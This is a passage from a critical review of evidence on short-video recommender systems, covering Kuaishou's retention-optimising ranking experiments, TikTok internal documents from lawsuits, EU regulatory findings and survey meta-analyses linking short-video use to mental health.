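Here *f* is the usual score and *b* is a small bonus whose size the platform keeps secret. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 from the rest.

The reminders had the opposite of the intended effect.

| Change during the campaign week | Whole treatment group | People who got a reminder because of the bonus |
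|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app | +2.2% | +13.5% |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.8% | +92.9% |
| Time watching videos | +2.7% | +16.8% |

The right-hand column is an estimate. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, as did 2.3% of the control group, because the clips could also appear without the bonus. The bonus therefore brought reminders to an extra 16.2% of the treatment group. If it affected nobody else, the average increase among those extra people was about six times the whole group's (1 ÷ 0.162).

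Chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase. Luo and colleagues treat each user's eight days as separate observations, which makes their estimates look more precise than they are. Correcting for this would widen the margins of error by a factor of at most 2.8, and the increase in total time would still be more than twice its margin of error. As one would expect, people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no change. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign did not apply to, also did not change.

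It is much harder to believe that a clip of under 30 seconds nearly doubled someone's use at night by itself. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender caused the rest of the increase. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity clips to some people who would have liked them, so it could not learn this preference. The bonus made it show them one. When people watched, the recommender updated its estimate of their tastes and chose better clips for them, even after the campaign ended.

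The timing fits this account. Total use in the treatment group stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the bonus ended, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. If the reminder had only caught people's attention, its effect should have worn off sooner.

Celebrity clips' share of people's feeds rose only from 2.03% to 2.06% during the campaign, while the share of game clips rose from 3.92% to 4.07%. If the recommender had detected a taste for celebrities, celebrity clips should have gained the most. Luo and colleagues point out that the categories that gained most tended to be those celebrity fans were already getting, so the recommender may have learned something broader than an interest in celebrities.

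A simpler explanation is that people who are awake at 3 a.m. get more games and cartoons. A group that stayed up later would then see more of them even if the recommender had learned nothing new. This can't explain why the group stayed up later, but it weakens the changes in the feed as evidence of learning. Comparing what the two groups received at the same hour of the night would help show whether the recommender had learned anything.

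## What the platforms' own tests and internal documents show

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a ranking system at Kuaishou that learns to shorten the time until each person next opens the app. The system's live test is the most direct published evidence that ranking affects how often people come back.

### Learning to shorten the gap

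Platforms define retention as the share of users who return, usually the next day. Recommenders are hard to train on retention because a return can't be attributed to a single clip. Someone who watches 40 clips over breakfast and opens the app again at noon might have come back because of any of them, or for an unrelated reason. Cai and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from rewards that may arrive much later.

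Here the program's action is to set the weights in the score:

1. A person opens the app, which requests clips. Existing models predict eight responses to each candidate clip, including watch time, likes, follows and comments.
2. The program picks eight weights between 0 and 4 for this person at this moment, and the app shows the six clips with the highest weighted sums.
3. The program adds up the seconds watched and the likes, follows, comments and shares, and treats the total as an immediate reward. The app keeps requesting clips until the person leaves.
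4. When the person next opens the app, the program records the gap since the last request and credits it to the session that came before.
5. The program adjusts how it picks weights, aiming for shorter gaps and larger immediate rewards.

For the gaps, the goal is to make this sum as small as possible:

$$T_1 + \gamma T_2 + \gamma^2 T_3 + \dots$$

T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ is the gap after the next one, and so on. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so the tenth gap still counts for about 63% as much as the first. Counting later gaps discourages a feed that brings people back once and then bores them. In a simulation built from public viewing logs, people returned after 2.00 days on average when a basic version of the program ignored later gaps, and after 1.96 days when it counted them.

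The raw gap between sessions is a poor guide to the feed's effect because it also depends on bedtimes, weekends and the news. The program therefore divides each gap by a prediction for that session. Suppose 60% of all gaps are shorter than 10 hours, and a separate model gives one person a 70% chance of returning within that time. The program multiplies the remaining 30% chance by 10 hours to get a predicted gap of 3 hours. If the person returns after 6 hours, the session scores 2, and if they return after 90 minutes, it scores 0.5. Lower scores are better, and the program caps them at 3 so that a single long gap, such as a two-week holiday, doesn't outweigh the other sessions.

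In the live test, Cai and colleagues randomly split users between the new program and an older method of searching for good weights. After about 100 days, people with the new program were opening the app 0.45% more often. Daily users were 0.2% higher, next-day retention 0.053% higher and seventh-day retention 0.063% higher. Kuaishou has since adopted the program.

People were assigned to the programs at random, so predisposition can't explain the difference. But both groups had a personalised feed with carefully chosen weights, so the result shows the gain from one improvement, not how much personalisation adds as a whole. Kalra's experiment comes closer to measuring that.

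Cai and colleagues regard retention as a reflection of satisfaction, but the program does not distinguish people who come back because they enjoy the clips from people who open the app without thinking and regret it. It also counts an unexpectedly long evening away from the phone as a failure.

### What a fraction of a per cent is worth

Kuaishou's engineers still judge new systems largely by how long people use the app and whether they come back. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) uses time in the app and seven-day retention as its main measures. *SaFRO* (2026), on Kuaishou's search function, compares its method with the 2023 program by simulating whether users would return the next day.

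Several other systems went through live tests. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that estimates the long-term value of linking a viewer with a particular creator. Kuaishou first used it to raise income from live streams, then tried it on short videos. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) accounts for when in a clip people respond, for example by giving more weight to late likes. *SWIM* (2026) evaluates about 70 whole lists of clips and picks the best one.

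| Source | Test | Change in time | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | More than 100 days | Not a main measure | App opened 0.45% more often |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs* | November to December 2024, 20% of users | Time in app +0.083% | Weekly retention +0.021% |
| *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling* | One month, tens of millions of users per group | Watch time +0.10% to +0.13% for each of three changes | Seven-day retention +0.162% in total |
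| *SWIM* | 7 days, 5% of traffic | Time in app +0.351% | Seven-day retention +0.048% |

These gains are tiny for any one person. Kuaishou's users average more than two hours a day, so a 0.351% increase is about 25 seconds a day. Someone who opens the app ten times a day would make one extra visit every 22 days if they opened it 0.45% more often.

The same gains are worth a lot to a company with 400 million daily users. An extra 25 seconds per user adds up to 2.8 million hours a day, all of which can carry advertising, and 0.2% more daily users is 800,000 people. Engineers sometimes overstate such totals. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs* equates a 0.02% gain in retention with millions of additional active users, but 0.02% of 400 million is 80,000, so the claim holds only if it counts the same people again each day.

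An average gain of 25 seconds could mean 25 more seconds for everybody or about 42 more minutes for one person in a hundred. The second would matter far more for wellbeing, but the published averages are consistent with both.

Fifty improvements of 0.35% each would together increase time spent by 19% if each kept its full effect. The real total is probably lower, because improvements overlap and companies tend to publish the ones that worked.

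Ranking also affects the balance between watching and interacting, so passive viewing is partly a result of what the recommender rewards. In the OneRec-V2 tests, likes, follows, comments and shares rose by 9.6% to 29.2%, while views of clips with little track record fell by 37% to 45%.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains the ranking on users' answers to questionnaires, which should reflect what people want better than watch time does. But its seven-day live test relies heavily on retention, time in the app and watch time. If people can use an app more without being happier with it, increased use is weak evidence that the questionnaires made the feed more satisfying.

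### A reminder worth a minute and a half

TikTok's internal tests have become public mostly through lawsuits. Fourteen American attorneys general investigated the company for more than two years, and their states sued it in October 2024. Kentucky's lawyers had badly redacted parts of their complaint, and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio recovered the hidden text by copying and pasting it. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes that text.

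TikTok introduced a reminder that, by default, prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the company's test, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." According to the documents, TikTok measured success partly by "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to revisit the design if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

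Later court filings put the acceptable loss of viewing time even lower. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the filings with the risk reports that TikTok and Meta file in the EU. It quotes TikTok's research and development chief as willing to accept a 5% drop in time spent on the app from screen-time features for minors and excessive users. For a teenager who watches for four hours a day, that is 12 minutes a day.

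According to one filing, screen-time tools had a measured effect on minors of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, well above Kentucky's figure. Ten minutes would be 9% of the average daily use in the Kentucky documents, which would have exceeded the 5% limit, but only 4% of a four-hour day. This second test may have involved heavier users or a different tool, but it is hard to tell because most of the released statistics are undated.

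Default settings greatly affected how many people had a tool turned on. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77% to 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which TikTok turns on for everyone. About 1.5% had screen-time breaks and 0.7% to 1.8% had sleep reminders. But a tool that is on by default can still have little effect if people can dismiss it. An undated internal study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos urging them to take a break.

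TikTok said that the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. It also pointed to features it had introduced voluntarily, such as default time limits and private accounts for users under 16. Chapman and Steinberg acknowledge that the released documents mostly support the plaintiffs' case, and that the companies say they haven't yet had a full chance to present other evidence. Still, TikTok ran the reminder test itself, and the result is good evidence that a prompt people can skip hardly shortens use. Academic trials have tested stronger interruptions.

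### What TikTok wrote about compulsive use

A summary by the Nebraska Attorney General quotes TikTok documents that describe compulsive use of the app as "rampant" and "baked into" the product, and that compare the app's psychological effect to a slot machine's. Allyn and colleagues quote TikTok's internal research, which links compulsive use to increased anxiety and to losses of memory formation, empathy and analytical skill. The research describes only a correlation, but the documents show that TikTok's staff regarded compulsive use as a widespread problem.

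One of the best-known claims from the lawsuits, that an average TikTok user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes, rests on weak assumptions. According to Allyn and colleagues, TikTok determined that people form a habit after 260 videos. Kentucky's lawyers treated this habit as an addiction, though the two are different, and multiplied 260 by eight seconds, the length of a very short clip. But the heaviest viewers in Yang and colleagues' data spent about 17 seconds on each clip, and at that pace 260 clips take 74 minutes.

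The figures for heavy use also conflict. Chapman and Steinberg report that about 13% of American minors on TikTok, nearly 9 million, used it for more than 3.5 hours a day. They also cite an internal finding that 10 million people, presumably American minors, used it for more than six hours, which TikTok labelled "objective harmful usage". If both counts covered American minors, the second couldn't be larger than the first. TikTok's document equates six hours with the 99th percentile, and 10 million is 1% of a billion, so that count probably covers users worldwide. The 9 million figure is also doubtful, because it implies that TikTok has about 69 million American minors, several times the number of Americans aged 13 to 17. The head counts are therefore unreliable, though the percentages may be sound.

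Notifications also bring people back. According to one TikTok document, their purpose is to get users "to open the App more and stay longer". An internal Instagram presentation at Meta reported that notifications triggered 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. Notifications may therefore contribute as much to the return visits in donated viewing logs as the choice of clips does.

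The documents contain much less about ranking, and Chapman and Steinberg note that the documents have yet to produce significant insights into recommender risks. In 2020, TikTok employees ran test accounts, and one reported reaching a "negative" feed 20 minutes after following several accounts that posted sad clips. The employee also felt sadder afterwards, though one person's mood during a work assignment is weak evidence.

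A larger internal experiment could be much more informative. In August 2026 US senators questioned TikTok about Chase Nasca, who took his own life at 16 in February 2022 after viewing a stream of clips about sadness and suicide. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to an internal review Bloomberg obtained, he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One death can't show what the changes would have done. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users would show how far the changes reduced exposure, and perhaps whether they affected use and mood.

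### Juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube to blame for the depression and anxiety of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70% of the total. The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection laws (The Independent, *Meta and YouTube found liable on all counts in landmark trial*, 2026).

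Witnesses in the Los Angeles trial included Kaley, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Instagram head Adam Mosseri. Much of the internal material described above comes from complaints and expert reports filed in related cases, so a jury may not have seen it. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with the plaintiff shortly before the trial, so the jurors did not rule on TikTok's For You feed.

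A Google spokesperson called YouTube "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site" (Good Morning America). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Jury selection for another Los Angeles trial, in which two plaintiffs are suing Meta and Snap, began on 28 October (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*).

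Huamani and Ortutay (2026) note in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits. It is limited evidence about feeds in general, because the jurors judged the harm to one person from whole products, including endless scroll and notifications, and nobody could show them how Kaley would have fared without those products.

### The European Commission's case

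EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks from their recommender systems, and to reduce them effectively. The European Commission has accused TikTok and Meta of failing to do so.

In its February 2026 findings on TikTok's addictive design, the European Commission also criticised the company for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors watch at night and how often people open the app. These signs are worth checking because high scorers in Yang and colleagues' logs returned more often and watched later in the day. The Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, which fits the company's own reminder test. The Commission based its findings on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to questions, along with published research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural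 addiction.

In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. It told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). The maximum fine is 6% of global annual revenue, or around $12 billion for Meta.

The findings of 6 November about TikTok's "rabbit holes" concern the recommender itself. Investigators chose to study clips that were legal and within TikTok's rules, reasoning that a clip about dieting may be harmless alone but harmful as one of hundreds. Martin reports that they obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "Not Interested" button stops working after a while. This is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues'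 tests, in which the button made a topic appear less often but did not always keep it away.

Outsiders can't check the Commission's tests because officials keep the methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Analyzing videos is also a better way to learn what a feed delivers than how viewers feel a month later. TikTok said the findings "distort our platform's architecture" and that it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

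In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of similar clips may harm wellbeing even when each clip follows the rules, according to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*. The main safeguard is dispersion, which breaks up runs of similar clips on sensitive themes, but the report gives no limit for how much repetition is acceptable. TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk with counts of videos it removed, although dispersion applies to videos that stay up. It also says that 2.6 million EU users had filtered out keywords or hashtags, but does not show whether they then saw less of what they wanted to avoid.

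The findings against TikTok were still preliminary in November 2026, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that earlier cases had taken a year or more at this stage. In September the Commission proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children.

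The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends clips and to give more weight to preferences that people state explicitly. This would help someone who watches dieting clips out of dread and never likes them, but it would not protect someone who likes or saves every sad clip.

Removing viewing time from the ranking would also change the feed for quiet viewers, who may be the majority. The Danish data donors liked only 2 or 3 clips in every 100. With so few likes to rank by, the feed might show them mostly clips that are popular overall. It would then resemble the feed in Kalra's experiment that was built for the average user, and that feed cut time in the app by a third.

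## Surveys linking short-video use to mental health

Most published research on short videos and wellbeing comes from surveys. Researchers use a single questionnaire to ask people how they use TikTok or Douyin and how they have been feeling, then check whether the answers are correlated. Two teams have combined these surveys in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies.

### Two reviews of much the same evidence

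*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies with 98,299 participants. Heavier use of short videos correlated with poorer mental health (0.21) and poorer cognition (0.34), on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Within mental health, the link was strongest for stress (0.34) and anxiety (0.33), and weaker for depression and loneliness (0.23 each). Within cognition, it was strongest for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (0.41), and attention (0.38). Body image and self-esteem had no overall link with use.

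To picture what these figures mean, divide people into a half that uses short videos more and a half that uses them less, then divide them again into halves with better and worse mental health. If both measures follow a bell curve, the share of the heavier users who are also in the worse-off half is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

where r is the correlation. With no correlation the share is 50%. At 0.21 it is 57%, and at 0.34 it is 61%. A teacher who guessed that the heavier viewers in a class were also its more anxious pupils would be right about 61 times in 100, while a coin toss would be right 50 times.

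The results depended heavily on how the studies measured use. Brown (2025) breaks down the results in the Reason magazine article *Study: Short-Form Video Isn't Rotting Your Brain*.

| How studies measured use | Link with poorer mental health | Link with poorer cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.20 |
| Emotional attachment to the apps | 0.14 | 0.55 |
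| Addiction questionnaire | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Brown argues that if scrolling caused the harm, people who scroll for longer should be clearly worse off, and that they aren't. The argument is stronger for mental health than for cognition. Brown calls the 0.20 correlation between scrolling time and cognition very weak, but it is twice the review's benchmark for a weak correlation. The cognitive results also come from only 14 studies, all Chinese, so the headline figure of 98,299 people doesn't apply to them.

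Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health*, reviewed 58 studies with 96,676 participants. They compared problematic use with what they call routine use, meaning time spent or frequency, and found a similar split.

| Outcome | Correlation with problematic use | Correlation with routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Anxiety | 0.38 | −0.02 |
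| Stress | 0.44 | 0.23 (one study) |

The 0.09 for depression is fragile, because leaving out any one of four studies made it statistically non-significant. The figure for anxiety could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.18 and 0.14. In their discussion, Tang and colleagues call the anxiety link significant and negative and suggest that ordinary viewing may relieve anxiety, but their results don't support that.

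The two reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Of the 58 studies Tang and colleagues reviewed, 55 were from China, and 74% of the studies in the earlier review were from Asia. Nearly all of the evidence also comes from measuring people only once. Tang and colleagues included a few studies that followed people over time, but used only the first round of answers from each.

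### Counting distress twice

Tang and colleagues describe problematic use as involving psychological dependence, emotional distress and impaired functioning. A questionnaire based on that definition will link high scores with distress even if short videos do no harm, because it measures distress. The Bergen question about forgetting personal problems has a similar flaw.

In this invented example, four people each watch short videos for an hour a day, and the viewing does not affect how they feel. Ana and Ben are content. Cara and Dan have been miserable for months because of trouble at home. Each person rates three statements from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often") and then fills in a separate distress questionnaire.

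| | "I watch for longer than I planned" | "I watch to forget my worries" | "I get irritable when I can't watch" | Addiction score | Distress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Dan | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Answers to the first statement don't correlate with distress, but the total addiction score does, at 0.93. This is because Cara and Dan have worries to forget and are irritable whether or not they can watch. A survey of these four people would show a link between short-video addiction and distress, even though the videos didn't cause the distress.

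American researchers used a video game questionnaire with a similar statement, "I play video games so I can forget about my problems", according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center.

With more items and more varied people, the artificial correlation would be much smaller than 0.93. Suppose a questionnaire has k items, of which m each have a correlation of d with distress and the rest have none. If the average correlation between items is c, the total score's correlation with distress is

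$$\frac{m\,d}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,c}}$$

If the items on a six-item questionnaire like the Bergen scale correlate at 0.4 with each other, and only the distress-related items correlate with a mental health measure, at 0.5 each, then two such items would give the whole questionnaire a correlation of 0.24 with that measure. Three would give 0.35. On the Bergen scale, the obvious candidates are the questions about forgetting personal problems, feeling restless without the app, and harm to work or studies. The pooled correlations for addiction questionnaires were 0.32 with mental health in one review and 0.34 with depression in the other, so overlap between the questions alone could produce correlations of about this size. The 0.4 and 0.5 are guesses, though, and the true contribution of overlap may be smaller.

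The same problem affects the findings on self-control. Addiction questionnaires ask whether people have tried and failed to cut down, and someone who struggles to resist impulses will have failed to cut down on many things. Dolan (2025), in *Large meta-analysis links TikTok and Instagram Reels to poorer cognitive and mental health*, reports that Nguyen and colleagues prefer the explanation that fast, rewarding clips make slower tasks such as reading feel dull and train people to act on impulse. Both explanations could be true, but a correlation between two measures of self-control is poor evidence for either.

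Deleting the awkward items would go too far, because if endless scrolling has made someone restless without a phone, that restlessness is part of the harm. Researchers could instead report results with and without those items, much as Yang and colleagues reset individual Bergen answers when they compared high and low scorers' logs. A link with depression would be much more convincing if it remained without them.

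Differences between questionnaires make the problem harder to correct. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under and counted 15 different questionnaires for problematic short-video use. A questionnaire with more questions about mood should produce a stronger link with depression, so two studies could disagree simply because they used different ones.

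### Reported use against logged use

When questionnaires on addiction and distress ask overlapping questions, their scores can seem too closely linked. Poor memory usually makes the link between viewing time and distress look weaker than it is, because people make random errors when they estimate how long they watched. None of the 42 studies that Ebster and colleagues reviewed used viewing logs.

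Griffiths and colleagues, whose logs from 103 people supplied some of the earlier session figures, also tested how well a typical survey question measures use. They asked "In the past month, how often have you used TikTok?", with five answers ranging from "never" to "constantly", and compared the answers with each person's TikTok file for the same month.

| Logged measure | Rank correlation with the survey answer |
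|---|---|
| Sessions | 0.65 |
| Clips liked | 0.59 |
| Clips delivered | 0.55 |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 0.40 or 0.47 (the paper gives both) |

Participants' answers ranked them in roughly the right order of use, and matched the number of sessions best, which is closest to what the question asks. But use varied widely among people who gave the same answer. Of two participants who said they used TikTok "sometimes", one received 99 clips in the month and the other received 19,526. Most people chose "often" or "constantly", so the question hardly separated moderate users from very heavy ones.

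Survey questions about hours of use tend to be less accurate. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues that found an average correlation of 0.38 between self-reported and logged digital media use. They also cite a study in which iPhone users' estimates of their weekly social media use had almost no correlation with their phones' records (0.04).

If people's mistakes are unrelated to their mood, the effect on a survey is easy to calculate:

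$$r_{\text{survey}} = r_{\text{true}} \times r_{\text{report, log}}$$

When self-reported viewing time correlates with logged time at 0.38, a true correlation of 0.26 between viewing time and poor mental health would appear in a survey as 0.10, which is what Nguyen and colleagues found for time spent. Brown's argument that hours hardly matter is therefore weaker than it seems, because inaccurate self-reports could hide a moderate link.

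However, errors in self-reported use may be related to mood. Griffiths and colleagues cite Sewall and colleagues' finding that people with more depressive symptoms estimated their use less accurately. If unhappy people also tend to overestimate their use, perhaps out of guilt, surveys would exaggerate the link between use and poor mental health rather than hide it.

There is a hint of this in the Australian data. Eating disorder symptoms correlated at 0.18 with people's own ratings of their TikTok use, but at −0.01 with the number of clips they received and 0.03 with the number of sessions. With 103 people, the gap between 0.18 and −0.01 is only just larger than chance would usually produce. Griffiths and colleagues also tested directly whether people with eating disorders were less accurate and found no sign of it, but they acknowledge the study was too small to detect a modest difference.

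After adjustment for self-rated use, age and gender, each extra point on the symptom questionnaire was associated with about half as many sessions of more than an hour, but a diagnosis was associated with nearly twice as many. These conflicting results shouldn't carry much weight until a larger study repeats them.

Bad estimates also undermine advice about how much viewing is too much. Ebster and colleagues associate heavy use, typically four or more hours a day, with more anxiety, depression and inattention. But the studies they reviewed set the threshold for excessive use anywhere from two to seven hours a day, and only two observed changes above four hours. One of those two compared the brain responses of 14 Austrian students who said they watched for more than four hours with those of 15 who said they watched for less than three. The researchers chose the four-hour cutoff themselves,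 so the study can't show that harm starts there. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30.

### Suicidal thoughts and loss of control

Duan and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* on 23 November 2026 that separated viewing time from loss of control. They surveyed 10,048 people aged 10 to 18 in southern China once a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *Short-Form Videos and Children's Mental Health* (2026), a summary on the online-safety education site Children of the Digital Age. Libertad Digital's *Vinculan el consumo compulsivo de pantallas con un aumento de conductas autolíticas* (2026) gives 18,000 participants, which may include people left out of the main analysis. It also reports that self-injury was more common above two hours a day.

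In the first survey, 11.2% of participants reported high viewing time only, 14.6% high addictive use only, and 10.2% both. About 48% of the heavy viewers therefore had high addiction scores, compared with 19% of everyone else. The two measures were related, but most people with high addiction scores were not heavy viewers.

Duan and colleagues then counted the yearly surveys in which each person reported both patterns. Each additional such survey was associated with higher risks of all five outcomes.

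| Outcome | Increase in risk per additional survey with both patterns |
|---|---|
| Behavioural difficulties | 66% |
| Suicide attempt | 63% |
| Emotional difficulties | 47% |
| Self-injury | 33% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 26% |

About 4% of participants reported a suicide attempt. If 3 in 100 of those who never reported both patterns had attempted suicide, and the risk rose by 63% with each survey in which people reported both, the figure would be about 5 in 100 for people who reported them once, 8 for those who reported them twice, and 13 for those who reported them all three times. That would be a useful warning sign for a parent or doctor, whatever the cause.

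The cause is much less clear. Duan and colleagues adjusted the risks for other factors, but the summary does not list them, so it is unclear whether they included depression at the start. A teenager who was depressed throughout the three years would probably watch a lot, feel out of control and think about suicide in every survey. Unless the team adjusted for early depression, this would look like harm that builds up with viewing. The risks are also for people with both high viewing time and high addiction scores, so the effect of viewing time alone can't be separated out. The addiction questions overlap with distress here too, especially with emotional difficulties.

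Participants who went from reporting both patterns to reporting neither no longer had a significantly higher risk of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury than those who had low levels of both throughout. However, this group was too small to establish that cutting down protects people. About 1,025 people reported both patterns in the first survey, and only some of them changed. Even if all of them had, the overall rate of 4% would imply only about 41 suicide attempts, so the study could have missed a substantial extra risk of attempts. The people who changed still had a 63% higher risk of emotional difficulties and a 120% higher risk of behavioural ones. Those difficulties may have come first, or they may take longer to fade than the viewing habit.

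American evidence also links poor mental health more to loss of control than to hours of use, though it covers social media and phones in general. The study with the video game question followed nearly 4,300 children. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports that those with high or rising addictive use of social media or phones had two to three times the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at addictive screen use* that the results linked poor mental health to feeling that use was compulsive or harmful, or to using technology to avoid problems, and not directly to time spent.

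None of the quoted statements mentions suicide, so overlapping questions can't fully explain this result. Predisposition can still explain it, because a child with serious problems is at higher risk of suicide with or without a phone.

### Both directions within one teenager

Comparing teenagers with each other mixes the effects of viewing with lasting differences between them, such as temperament, family income and genes. Following the same teenagers for years lets researchers compare each one with their own usual level. If Mia usually scores higher than Noah on both problematic use and depression, the difference might be due to their families. But if Mia's depression rises above her own usual level in the year after her use does, her family background is a much less likely explanation, because it was already there before the rise.

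Models of this kind can test both directions at once. In a simple version, U is how far a person's use is above or below their own average in a given year, and D is the same for depression:

$$D_{t+1} = aD_t + bU_t$$

$$U_{t+1} = cU_t + dD_t$$

A positive b means that unusually high use tends to come before unusually high depression, and a positive d means that unusually high depression tends to come before unusually high use. If both are positive, each raises the other, but the increases need not keep growing. If b and d were both 0.1, for example, a rise of 1 in use would add 0.1 to depression the following year, which would add 0.01 to use the year after that.

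The largest study covered here to test this question is the American cohort study described by Dolan, which found such a cycle for depression but not anxiety. Jason Nagata of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues analysed five yearly surveys of 11,279 young people who were 12 on average at the start. Each year, those with a social media account rated six signs of addiction from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very often"), while a parent or caregiver reported on the child's depression and anxiety. Because different people gave the two sets of ratings, a teenager's low mood couldn't skew both and create a false correlation. But parents may miss worries that a child keeps private, which could be one reason the study found no cycle for anxiety.

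Average addiction scores stayed between 1.86 and 2.10, so most of the teenagers had few signs of a problem. The questionnaire covered social media in general, so someone who checks messages compulsively could score as high as someone who can't stop watching Reels. An outside event such as bullying could still increase both use and depression.

Panel studies of the amount of use give weaker or less consistent results. Dolan reports that an analysis of more than 17,000 British people aged 10 to 21 found that higher estimated social media use predicted a later drop in life satisfaction only at certain ages, which differed between girls and boys. Several members of Nagata's team found in 2025 that American children who spent more time on social media in early adolescence tended to have more depressive symptoms later. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, objected in Science Media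 Centre's *expert reaction to study on social media use in adolescence* that the effects were so small they were probably statistical noise. In a sample of 11,000 people, even a correlation of 0.02 is statistically significant, and a slight bias in how children report their hours could easily produce one.

A meta-analysis of 153 longitudinal studies also found that greater social media use was associated with depression in children and adolescents, according to Epocrates' *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (2026). The link was strongest in early adolescence. It was also strongest in measures reported by the young people or their parents, as one would expect if part of the link comes from how people answer questions.

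Self-reports may be much more accurate for tracking one person's use over time than for comparing different people. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study by Irmer and Schmiedek in which people rated their TikTok use each day. The ratings' correlation with screen-time records was 0.58 between people, but 0.93 between the same person's days. Asking short-video users about their viewing and mood every day for some months would therefore avoid much of the error in today's surveys, and it could pick up effects that develop over days or weeks, which yearly surveys miss.

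## Passive watching compared with active use

Total viewing time does not measure what people do in the app. A popular hypothesis in social media research is that active use (posting, commenting, messaging) improves wellbeing, while passive use (looking at other people's posts without responding) harms it. If this were true of short video, it would be a concern for nearly all users, since people who donated their TikTok logs left only about 2 to 12 likes per 100 views.

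The hypothesis began with research on Facebook. In 2010 Burke and colleagues distinguished four things people did there: sending messages, comments and likes to particular friends, receiving them, broadcasting news to everyone they knew, and looking at other people's pages. According to *Observed Instagram use and satisfaction with life*, later researchers combined sending and broadcasting into "active use", called looking "passive use", and dropped receiving.

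In 2017 Verduyn and colleagues proposed that active users feel connected because they get replies and support. Passive users, they suggested, feel envious because they see friends' holidays and promotions and compare their own lives unfavourably. Other researchers emphasise the contact that passive users miss. Bournemouth University reports a study led by Zoe Taylor in which loneliness explained the link between passive use and distress.

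### From friends to strangers

Even on networks of friends, the results are mixed. *Don't put all social network sites in one basket* (Masciantonio, Bourguignon and colleagues, 2021) compared four platforms in a survey of 793 French-speaking adults in April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdowns. People one standard deviation higher on passive Facebook use were 0.13 standard deviations higher on how often they compared themselves unfavourably with others (β = 0.13), with the other factors in the model held constant. These comparisons were in turn associated with lower wellbeing, as the hypothesis predicts.

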